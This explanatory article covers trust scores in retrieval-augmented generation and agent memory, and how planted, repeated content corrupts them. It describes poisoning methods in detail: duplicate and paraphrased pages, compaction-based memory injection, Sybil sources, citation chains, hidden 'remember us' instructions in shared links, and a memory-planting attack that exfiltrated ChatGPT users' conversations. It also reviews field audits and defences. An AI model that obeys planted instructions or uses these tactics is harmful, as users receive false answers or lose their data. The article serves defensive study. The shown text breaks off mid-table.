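# Trust scores for retrieved and remembered text, and how they withstand repeated planted content

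## How retrieval and memory systems decide which text to use

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training, which stops at some date and leaves out private documents. Developers therefore connect models to outside text in two main ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages from a document collection for each question, and the model uses them to answer. In agent memory, an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment form) saves text in one session and reads it back in later ones.

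Some retrieval and memory systems give each text an explicit trust score, a number that sets how much the text counts in ranking, voting or answering. Many have no such score, and a text's weight depends instead on mechanisms built for other purposes, through factors such as how closely its wording matches a question or how often a claim appears. Anyone who can add text can influence these mechanisms. Security researchers call it poisoning when planted content changes a system's later answers or actions.

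The example used throughout is a shop's support assistant that receives the question "How many days do I have to return a heater?" The shop's policy page gives 30 days. A customer with a sixty-day-old heater has put four copies of another page where the assistant will read them, and each copy gives 90 days.

### One question through a RAG system

The work starts before anyone asks anything. The system cuts its documents into passages, and an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the question arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector too. The system compares the question's vector with every passage's vector and keeps the k passages that score highest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the whole procedure in two lines:

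R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D is the collection, Dᵢ is one document in it, E is the encoder, and σ is the similarity measure (often the cosine of the angle between two vectors). R is the set of k retrieved passages. The language model F then receives the question, those passages and an instruction P, and produces the answer y.

With k = 5, the policy page and all four false copies enter the prompt, which the model receives as one stretch of text. The model has no other access to the collection, so a passage outside the top five cannot affect its answer.

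Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the same path more finely, into outside sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and response delivery. Their central point about security is that an attacker who controls some of the outside text can attack the system without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees.

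### One fact through an agent memory

When text is stored in memory, it is used later and loses some of its context. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define an agent memory as a persistent store, a write function that turns the agent's current context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function that maps a query to some of the stored entries. The agent then acts on the retrieved entries.

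Suppose the shop's assistant reads one of the false pages on Monday while helping a customer and writes "returns accepted within 90 days" into its memory. On Thursday the owner of the old heater asks for a refund, the system retrieves the entry, and the assistant approves it. By then the page may be gone, leaving only a sentence in the assistant's own notes that looks like information it already had.

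Dash and colleagues list four occasions on which agents write to memory. Incoming text may instruct the agent to remember something. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, may direct it to save whatever seems relevant. The system may summarise a long history when the context fills up or the session ends, a step known as compaction. Or the agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model selects what to store.

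*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a planted entry, even once successfully written to memory, has no effect if it ranks too low for the query at hand. How much ranking matters depends on the agent's design. Of the two agent programs that Dash and colleagues tested, OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, while HERMES loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry there doesn't need to rank well.

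### Where copies gain weight

The simplest advantage of planting several copies is that they take up more of the prompt. Four copies fill four of the five positions. If the system retrieves only four passages (k = 4) and the copies match the question better than the policy page does, the true passage drops out and no later step can recover it. Near-duplicates cause the same problem in ordinary collections, without any attacker. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) reports that plain nearest-neighbour retrieval already collapses when near-duplicates make up about one in a thousand pairs of passages.

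The usual remedy is to delete near-duplicates before indexing. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes several methods, including locality-sensitive hashing, which finds likely near-duplicates without comparing every pair of texts. That would remove verbatim copies of the heater page. Rewritten versions are harder to catch because the filter has to compare meanings, and honest reports of the same fact by different people also have similar meanings. A filter strict enough to catch every paraphrase will delete some real corroboration, meaning support from reports with different evidence origins.

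Repeating a claim gives it more votes if the system gets an answer from each passage separately and picks the most common one. In this example, 90 days wins four to one. Removing exact copies makes the count one to one, so the system needs another way to break the tie. If the four passages are paraphrases instead of copies, this step doesn't remove them, and the count stays four to one.

Most RAG systems don't formally count how many passages support each claim. The model reads all the passages at once, and whether it then favors the claim that most of them make has to be tested. The results depend on whether anything contradicts the repeated claim. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition without conflicting passages, using invented facts so that the models could know the answers only from the documents.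 Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four small open models tested, did no better with five copies of a document (72.1% of questions correct) than with one (72.6%), but it answered 87.8% correctly with five documents of different genres.

The results differ for contested questions. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with about nine web passages each, and gave four models evidence that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70 to 77% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 63 to 68% for distinct documents. When the answer did change, it took slightly more paraphrases than distinct documents to change it, so each paraphrase is not simply more persuasive. Given the full mixed set, the models' answers matched the majority of passages about 70% of the time. Those sets were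 nearly balanced on average, so this result doesn't show how strongly a four-to-one majority would affect the answer. For the heater, 90 days is the more likely answer, but not a certain one.

In memory, repetition can raise a stored number directly. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, propose a system, BeliefMem, that keeps several candidate conclusions side by side, each with a confidence p. An observation that supports a conclusion with strength Δ updates it by a rule known as noisy-OR:

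new p = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

The system treats a claim as wrong only if every piece of support for it fails, so each mention reduces the remaining doubt. New entries start with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, the system cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25. The example below uses 0.7 as both the starting score and the strength of every mention, and assumes the assistant reads the policy page first.

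| Passage read | Confidence in "30 days" | Confidence in "90 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy page | 0.70 | no entry yet |
| First false copy | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Second false copy | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Third false copy | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Fourth false copy | 0.25 | 0.99 (the cap) |

If the policy page comes last, the same rule cuts the score for "90 days" from 0.99 to 0.25 and adds "30 days" with a score of 0.70. Repetition raises a claim's score, but a later contradiction lowers it sharply, so an attacker has to repeat the planted claim and make sure it appears after any text that contradicts it. The multiplication is valid only for independent mentions, so it isn't valid for copies.

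Liao and colleagues designed BeliefMem to handle noise. As evidence accumulated, the true conclusion ended with the highest confidence in 87.68% of cases, whereas a baseline that used raw frequency as its confidence failed to converge reliably. They also injected false conclusions and found that BeliefMem corrected them nearly twice as often as a memory without probabilities. This tests recovery from a bad entry, which is easier than handling an opponent who keeps supplying fresh support for it.

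Other designs share this principle. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), a language model judges whether each new fact reinforces, weakens or contradicts a stored opinion, and the system adjusts the opinion's confidence accordingly. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) requires that a fact confirmed many times be harder to overwrite than a single remark. This is sensible for honest input, but it also protects a false entry that has been planted repeatedly, making it harder for the shop's later correction to replace it. *Retention Consequence in Lifecycle Memory Control* (2026) reduces this effect by keeping two scores for each item, one for how trustworthy it is and one for how much harm forgetting it would do, so a detail can become familiar without becoming permanent. Corroboration still counts toward the trust score, however,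 so the system has to distinguish independent confirmation from repetition of the same claim.

Compaction, in which a model condenses a long history, is the least visible of these routes. The model keeps what seems important, and repetition makes a statement seem important. Dash and colleagues exploited this by repeating a malicious statement, verbatim or reworded, across the agent's inputs. The statement reached OpenClaw's memory in 45.1% of attempts and HERMES's in 85.2%.

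### Three questions behind a trust score

A trust score could in principle correct for all this. But the term refers to at least three different measurements, and a system that performs well on one may be useless on another.

Some trust scores rate how malicious a text looks by checking it for hidden commands, odd phrasing or statistical anomalies. They work best on attacks that cannot avoid these signs. When Dash and colleagues ran PromptArmor, a filter built on a 70-billion-parameter model, it flagged 84% of memory attacks with recognisable markers such as explicit commands, but 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts, past experiences or routine procedures. A page that falsely gives a return period of 90 days, for example, contains nothing to flag.

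A trust score can be based on source reliability, an estimate of how often a source's claims are true. The shop's own site would score well. But new sources are easy to create. Someone who registers four new domains has four sources with no record, and a system that estimates reliability from agreement among sources may find that they agree perfectly. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain their combined weight.

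The system can record whether an entry came from the user, an authenticated tool or the open web, and weight it accordingly. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a trusted monitor labels each memory by its channel when the agent writes it. The monitor ignores the content, so the wording of an entry can't improve its label. The label doesn't establish whether an entry is true, since users make mistakes and many web pages are accurate.

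Similarity to the question doesn't establish who wrote a passage, where it was published, or how often its author has been wrong. In the retrieval formula, σ compares a vector made from the question with a vector made from the passage, and neither vector has to include that information. The same sentence gets the same score on the shop's site and on the attacker's.

A passage's similarity to a question does not reliably indicate whether it contains the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built 250 pairs of documents. One document in each pair named the subject of the question several times, starting with its first words, but never gave the answer. The other gave the answer in one sentence among eight unrelated ones. Eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 8.0% of pairs. When the team added a false answer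 to the first document, the models scored it higher every time, and GPT-4o answered worse with that document than with none. In a gentler test, with everything else equal, most of the retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher. The 250 pairs were extreme because they combined several retriever weaknesses, but an attacker who chooses the wording of a planted passage can do the same.

### The attacker's powers and the measures of success

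Most of this research assumes an outside attacker with limited means, who can publish a page, feed text to a tool or talk to a shared assistant. In Dash and colleagues' work on agent memory, the attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt, pose as the user or see the model's reasoning, and does not know which model is running. The attacker can only plant text in web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs that the agent will encounter in its normal work. Dash and colleagues leave out assistants whose users share one memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another attack, MINJA, which puts lasting malicious records into an agent's memory through queries alone.

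Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe attacks that begin by corrupting the collection before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers they classified describe defences that begin at that stage.

Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the system gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. *Utility retained* is the system's accuracy under attack divided by its normal accuracy. Suppose an assistant normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Under attack, it answers 60 correctly, gives the attacker's answer to 30 and refuses 10. The attack success rate is 30%, and utility retained is 60/80, or 75%. Attack success rate means little without utility retained, because a defence that refused every question would reduce both to zero.

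Papers define attack success differently. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the malicious instruction is in the store, and separately report how often a stored instruction influences a later session. For the repetition attack on compaction, the instruction was stored in 45% of attempts on OpenClaw and 85% on HERMES, and stored instructions influenced a later session 11.3% and 69.9% of the time, respectively. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that changed behaviour, about 5% on OpenClaw and 60% on HERMES. Xu and colleagues warn more generally against ranking headline rates from different studies, because the studies allow attackers different amounts of planted text, and one attacker may know the exact question in advance while another knows only its topic.

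## Planted content found in deployed chatbots

Planted content also turns up in chatbots that the public uses. Unlike in a laboratory test, nobody controls what else these chatbots read, so a false answer alone isn't enough to identify what produced it. The attacker may have published a claim so often that copies filled the search results, or the topic may have been so obscure that one page was enough. The text may also have entered a chatbot's memory, where one copy can affect every later conversation. A filter that removes copies can't help in the last two cases, because the attacker needed only one.

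### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in bulk. The sites take all their content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard.

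Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. The Decoder, an AI news site, cites traffic data showing that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suspected that the sites were aimed at chatbots and named the practice "LLM grooming". Its researchers described this only as a potential intent in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, and the Finnish company Check First traced the sites to an IT company in Crimea. They also found that links to the network on Wikipedia and X had grown exponentially since February 2022. Such links can make the material seem more credible, because readers and search programs then reach it through a better-regarded site.

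NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, about 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. The 15 stories are part of a larger set, which Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* (2025) puts at 207 or more provably false claims. NewsGuard's Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that the outputs of Western AI systems now incorporate the network's 3.6 million articles. Their audit doesn't support this, because publishing an article doesn't put it into a chatbot's search results or training data.

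### Why two audits reported 33% and 5%

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a much lower number. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim they were asked about and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

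Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. Another three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and the other five concerned details too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The totals below add up the citations given for each question in the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
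|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims, widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Two of the questions had almost the same wording. None of the 32 answers cited Pravda when the question was whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. When the question named Armenia instead, Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers.

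Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which reputable sources have published little. Fact-checkers had addressed the Ukrainian claim, but a search about Armenia may have returned little besides Pravda. Obscurity alone wasn't enough, since five of the ten narrow questions drew no Pravda citations. The choice of chatbot also mattered, as 28 of the 34 citations came from Copilot.

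The explanation also fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. By the study's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and it never cited Pravda. Its errors may have come from other websites or from text it had learned in training. Gemini may also have made them up, which Alyukov and colleagues say they can't fully rule out.

Some of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions, since the three broad ones pull the average down. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 21 false answers had come from the 160 answers to NewsGuard's own five questions, the rate for those questions would be only 13%.

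The wording of the questions is another likely cause. All 13 questions in the later study are plain yes-or-no questions, such as whether Zelensky banned Truth Social, which invite the chatbot to check the claim. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules, so outsiders can't rescore the answers.

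Timing may also have contributed. NewsGuard published its report in March 2025, and the other team ran its test in April. By then, the report and news coverage of it had put debunkings of some of these stories online, which may have filled the gaps the stories had occupied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the stories from NewsGuard's report as false and linked to fact-checkers.

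NewsGuard's design is good for finding failures. A chatbot that repeats a false story under a difficult prompt has a real weakness, but the failure rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into it. Alyukov and colleagues asked questions closer to ordinary use, and because the questions vary in obscurity, the results give a clue about the cause. With only 13 questions and one day of testing, they can't give a general rate either. Neither team varied the number of copies of a claim, so neither can show whether the network's volume mattered. Testing that would take pairs of equally obscure claims, one published once and the other hundreds of times.

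I would not treat data voids and deliberate planting as rivals in any case.

Lawfare describes narratives that saturate fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research group ISD, cites earlier findings that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the topic. But a network that publishes on everything will reach some data voids without having to identify them first. Publishing more would then help by covering more topics, even if repeating the same claim added nothing.

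### One page with no competition

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little an attacker needs to plant a false claim on a topic with little or no other coverage. For his article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above its search results) were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

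There was only one page, so repetition played no part in this. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search trend for the topic is a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. The shop's assistant would be in the same position if the shop had never published a return period for heaters. One false page would be the only evidence, and neither removing duplicates nor counting votes would change the answer. The assistant would need a rule for thin evidence, such as telling the customer that it had found only one page, from an unknown author.

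On 25 February an anonymous reader of Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from Grok that called the hot-dog page deliberately fake and described Germain's experiment. This is one person's anecdote, and nobody seems to have recorded what Grok answered before the BBC article came out. The answer fits the data-void explanation, because by then the article had filled the gap with competing text. A false return period for a heater is unlikely to get that kind of coverage.

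### Paid articles in bulk

Businesses usually want to influence topics that their competitors also have pages about. Agencies sell them generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing text so that AI assistants will find and use it. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that got major assistants to recommend an invented product as the best in its category within days (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *GEOHunter*).

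Tang and colleagues mapped one such operation. They ordered two articles about an invented company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. Then they searched for the other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same brands, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it wrote for several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. The analysis covers 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and 466,357 articles that the team classified as paid promotion.

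The team ordered two of the articles itself and inferred that the others were paid for. In a manual check, the rule correctly accepted 60 of 65 network accounts but also wrongly accepted five of seven ordinary ones. Seven accounts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason to treat the totals with caution.

As with Pravda, hardly anyone reads these accounts. The median account on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, has nine followers. Copies still spread quickly. The team found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, and within a pair the copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the original.

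The team then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the buyers' questions that the articles answered. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Counting copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that mentions the client, including genuine coverage, raises it to 20%. On another 14 questions, eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the category's leading brand in 68%.

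Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles rank bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Baidu's assistant Wenxin gave this ranking in two of three runs. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

Among the 14 clients, those with more articles didn't appear in more answers, and a separate test of 40 clients found no relation between the two either. Citations mattered more, as answers to the first set of questions named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% of the time otherwise. All these brands were clients of the network, so the comparison can't show how often answers would have named a brand that published nothing. Some also have genuine coverage that could explain why answers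 name them.

The platform made a clearer difference. Of the accounts that had written for the clients in the first set of questions, assistants cited 13 of the 62 on Baijiahao, a Baidu publishing platform, and 4 of the 391 on Bilibili. Wenxin cited the network most, at 18% of its pages, mainly through Baijiahao. An unknown account can therefore benefit from its platform's standing even though no editor has reviewed the article. A trust score that rates whole websites would have the same weakness.

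The chatbots' answers usually reflected strong competing text where it existed. When Tang and colleagues asked whether a stock-advice firm with a regulatory penalty on record was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty, although the network had published articles defending the firm. When they asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that advertises through the network, perhaps because there is little independent writing about GEO vendors.

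The network's articles also changed after the March broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example. Ranked lists fell from 50% of the promotional titles on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, and other formats took their place. A filter trained on the old titles would have missed many of the new ones. Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts instead, because they still shared titles and synchronised their posts.

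### Copies and distinct pages in a controlled test

Field studies can't separate the effect of the number of pages from the effects of a brand's fame or the quality of its articles. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, built a test called SearchGEO that can. It puts invented pages among real search results for 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. An attack succeeds if the answer recommends the attacker's product or service. The planted pages always appear among the ten results, so the test doesn't measure how hard it is to get a page retrieved.

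The team tested Gemini 3 Flash with one to three planted pages. Repeating a page from the same official-looking source barely changed the success rate. With distinct pages that seemed to come from an institution, a news outlet and a forum, the rate rose from 39% for one page to 55% for two and 77% for three. The pages' position in the list made no significant difference. Varied documents also worked better than copies in the test by Ross and colleagues, which had no attacker.

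An attacker therefore gains more from pages that look independent than from copies, and a near-duplicate filter removes the copies. The three pages still have one author, so their agreement isn't corroboration.

Chen and colleagues also tested a chain of citations, in which a review cites an official-looking page and a forum post cites both. Averaged over 13 models, the chain succeeded in 37.2% of cases, compared with 24.8% for distinct pages without cross-references and 14.2% for one official-looking page. The chain did best even though its citations show that everything in it comes from one page. Hidden commands to the model worked in only 0.3% of cases, so a trust score that checks for commands would guard against the weakest of these attacks.

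Across all the attacks, the success rate varied widely by model, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. But GPT-5.4-mini did badly on a smaller test about add-ons for OpenClaw, one of the two agent programs that Dash and colleagues attacked. Given three planted pages about an invented add-on, the model told the user to install the add-on in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT models searched little in the main test and suggest that these models rely on what they learned in training. That could explain both results, because training supplies knowledge about established products that competes with planted content, but probably very little about add-ons for a new program.

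Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented add-on, but it also gave no useful answers in the ten cases without an attack, so there was no utility for it to retain under attack. It rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of those ten cases.

### Planted memories

A planted memory can affect later conversations without competing in a web search, whereas a planted web page has to reach the search results each time someone asks. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to exploit this through "Summarize with AI" buttons. These buttons are links that pass an AI assistant a prompt with a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts like this, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

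The instruction concerns whom the assistant should trust, so a company that gets it into the assistant's memory has in effect written its own trust score. One click on a link can be enough. The company doesn't have to repeat the message or outrank a rival's page, because the attack depends only on the instruction staying in memory. Defending against it is also awkward because the link's text arrives as a prompt, as the user's own words normally do. A system that labels memories by channel could record the company's instruction as the user's wish unless it distinguishes what the user typed from what a link supplied.

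Microsoft's figures cover the prompts it found, not how many assistants followed them or how many recommendations changed. In response, Microsoft added prompt filtering and memory controls to its own assistant, Copilot, according to Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026).

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown in 2024 that a planted memory can be used to spy on a user as well as to promote a brand. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT's memory that February and made it widely available in September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes Rehberger's attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS. ChatGPT read untrusted text that contained instructions and stored them in its memory. Here too, a single successful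 write was enough for the app to send the attacker everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered from then on, in the current conversation and in new ones.

TechSpot reports that OpenAI first closed Rehberger's ticket because it considered the problem a "safety" issue rather than a security problem. After he built a working demonstration and opened a new ticket, OpenAI issued what TechSpot calls a partial fix. *ZombieAgent*, an account of later attacks by the security vendor Radware, also describes instructions in a shared file entering ChatGPT's memory and persisting there.

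Rehberger's attack had to write to memory and then send data out. Blocking the second step prevents the theft but can leave the planted entry in place. For the shop's assistant, the write alone would cause the harm, and a filter on outgoing data would miss it because no data would leave the system.

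## Repeated claims against credible sources in thirteen language models

A language model that can see who published each passage could defend against copies by giving an official page more weight than an anonymous one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models do this and whether repetition undoes it. Most of the 13 models they tested favoured official sources over individuals. But when a single social media account's claim appeared twice, all 13 switched to that claim, even though a government agency contradicted it.

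### Invented people and invented sources

A model that already knows the answer to a question may ignore both sources. Schuster and colleagues therefore asked only about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. They took 373 of these entities from an existing dataset called NeoQA and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of records that differ in only one value. In one pair, Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 in one record and on 14 August 1987 in the other. Without source labels, the models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither version was much more plausible than the other.

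The sources are fictional too, so what a model has learned about a real newspaper or ministry can't affect the result. The four types of source are government agencies, newspapers, named private individuals, and social media accounts with random usernames. For example, the 1986 birth date might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the 1987 date from a social media account.

Each prompt contains the two records as tables, a question, and two possible answers labelled A and B. The team recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, not written answers. Many models tend to choose a table because of its position, so the team ran every pair in both orders. A model that always chose the first table would then show no source preference.

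The models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

### The source-preference score

The score compares the same conflict with and without source labels. Let C be the prompt with two unlabelled tables and C′ the same prompt with a source named above each table. P′ is the raw probability that the model gives to a letter. The team first rescales the two letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then subtracts:

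P(A | C) = P′(A | C) / (P′(A | C) + P′(B | C))

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

For example, a model might give the 1986 date a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a label, and 0.70 when the 1986 table has the registry's name and the other has an account's name. The source preference (SP) is then 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points in favour of the registry. The subtraction removes any bias towards 1986 that the model has without the labels. Averaging SP over all the pairs gives the model's preference between the two types of source.

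### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a record with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both records had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media accounts below them. This ranking stayed the same when the team reworded the instructions or replaced the letters A and B with numbers.

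The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the team presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just reacting to large numbers.

The researchers assigned these labels, so none were false. On the open web, a page can claim any name and any number of readers. An attacker who fakes an official label benefits from the ranking without repeating a claim, as with the official-looking pages in Chen and colleagues' search test.

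Trust scores built by asking a model which sources it considers credible would be an unreliable guide to how much each source influences its answers. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their choices between conflicting records, using 15 pairings of sources on all 13 models, 195 cases in total. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's choices but was stronger. In 38, it was the reverse of those choices.

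The team also added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when two equally plausible records conflict and neither has a source. Seven of the models gave this option less than 4% probability, whether or not the records had labels. Without labels, only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59.4%. Most of these models would pick a return period for the heater even with no basis for the choice.

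### A second source or a second copy

When two social media accounts make the same claim against one government agency, the model receives both a second source and a second copy of the claim. Schuster and colleagues separated these by presenting the social media side in three ways, each time against a single government table. They measured how far each version moved the preference from its value when one account contradicted one agency.

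| Social media side of the conflict | Number of sources | Copies of the table | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two accounts named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

When the social media claim appeared in two tables from two accounts, every model favoured it over the government's version. This could be reasonable, since two people may have checked the fact separately. But when both accounts' names appeared above a single table, the models still favoured the government's version, so the second name had little effect without a second copy of the text.

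Showing one account's table twice is the most important test because it adds no evidence. Both tables have the same username and contents, so a careful reader would count them as one report. Any shift in preference is therefore a mistake, and this one was nearly as large as the shift from two accounts with a table each. On average, a second copy moves the preference by about 30 points and a second name by only 4 to 6. The comparison isn't perfect, since a model may overlook two names in one heading more easily than two separate tables.

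This also makes an attack easier, because one identity that repeats itself would work almost as well against these models as the several identities of a Sybil attack. If the shop's assistant ran on one of these models, labelling the 30-day policy as the shop's own could help against a single page that gives 90 days, but the customer could cancel that advantage by posting the page again under the same name.

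The models also mostly preferred a repeated record marked "No source available" over a single record with a named source. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither side had a source, so source labels reduce the effect but not enough to prevent it. Schuster and colleagues connect this weakness to the Pravda network, although the audits of that network didn't test for it.

### Telling a model to ignore repetition

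As the simplest remedy, the team told the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved all four model families back towards their original preferences. It worked better against one repeated account than against two accounts that agreed, which is desirable.

In most cases, though, it wasn't enough to restore the original ranking. The exception was the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. A shorter instruction that mentioned credibility but not repetition had a similar but slightly weaker effect.

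### Training a model to ignore repetition

The team then fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models, on examples of the problem. They kept one copy unchanged as a "teacher" and trained another, the "student", to answer a prompt with a repeated table the way the teacher answers the same prompt without the repetition.

The training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the student's answers move away from the teacher's:

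L = λ · D(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(U)) + (1 − λ) · D(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(R)), with λ = 0.2

U is a prompt that shows each table once, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. The functions f_t and f_s give the teacher's and the student's probabilities for answers A and B. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The λ term keeps the student's behaviour unchanged on ordinary prompts, and the 1 − λ term penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

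Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.65 on the ordinary prompt. The student also gives it 0.65 on that prompt, but only 0.35 when the opposing table appears twice. The ordinary prompt adds nothing to the loss. The repeated prompt adds 0.8 × 0.186, or about 0.15, and training reduces this by moving the student's 0.35 back towards 0.65.

The small training set had 1,500 prompts built from 12 entities, with only newspapers and private individuals as sources. The team tested the student on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as sources, two types it had not seen in training. They averaged seven training runs and gave the student the credibility instruction as well. The table shows the results in percentage points. The last column is the preference minus the shift, so a negative number means the repeated claim wins.

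| Government against | Model | Preference for government, no repetition | Shift from repetition | Preference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | Original | 29.6 | 45.9 | −16.3 |
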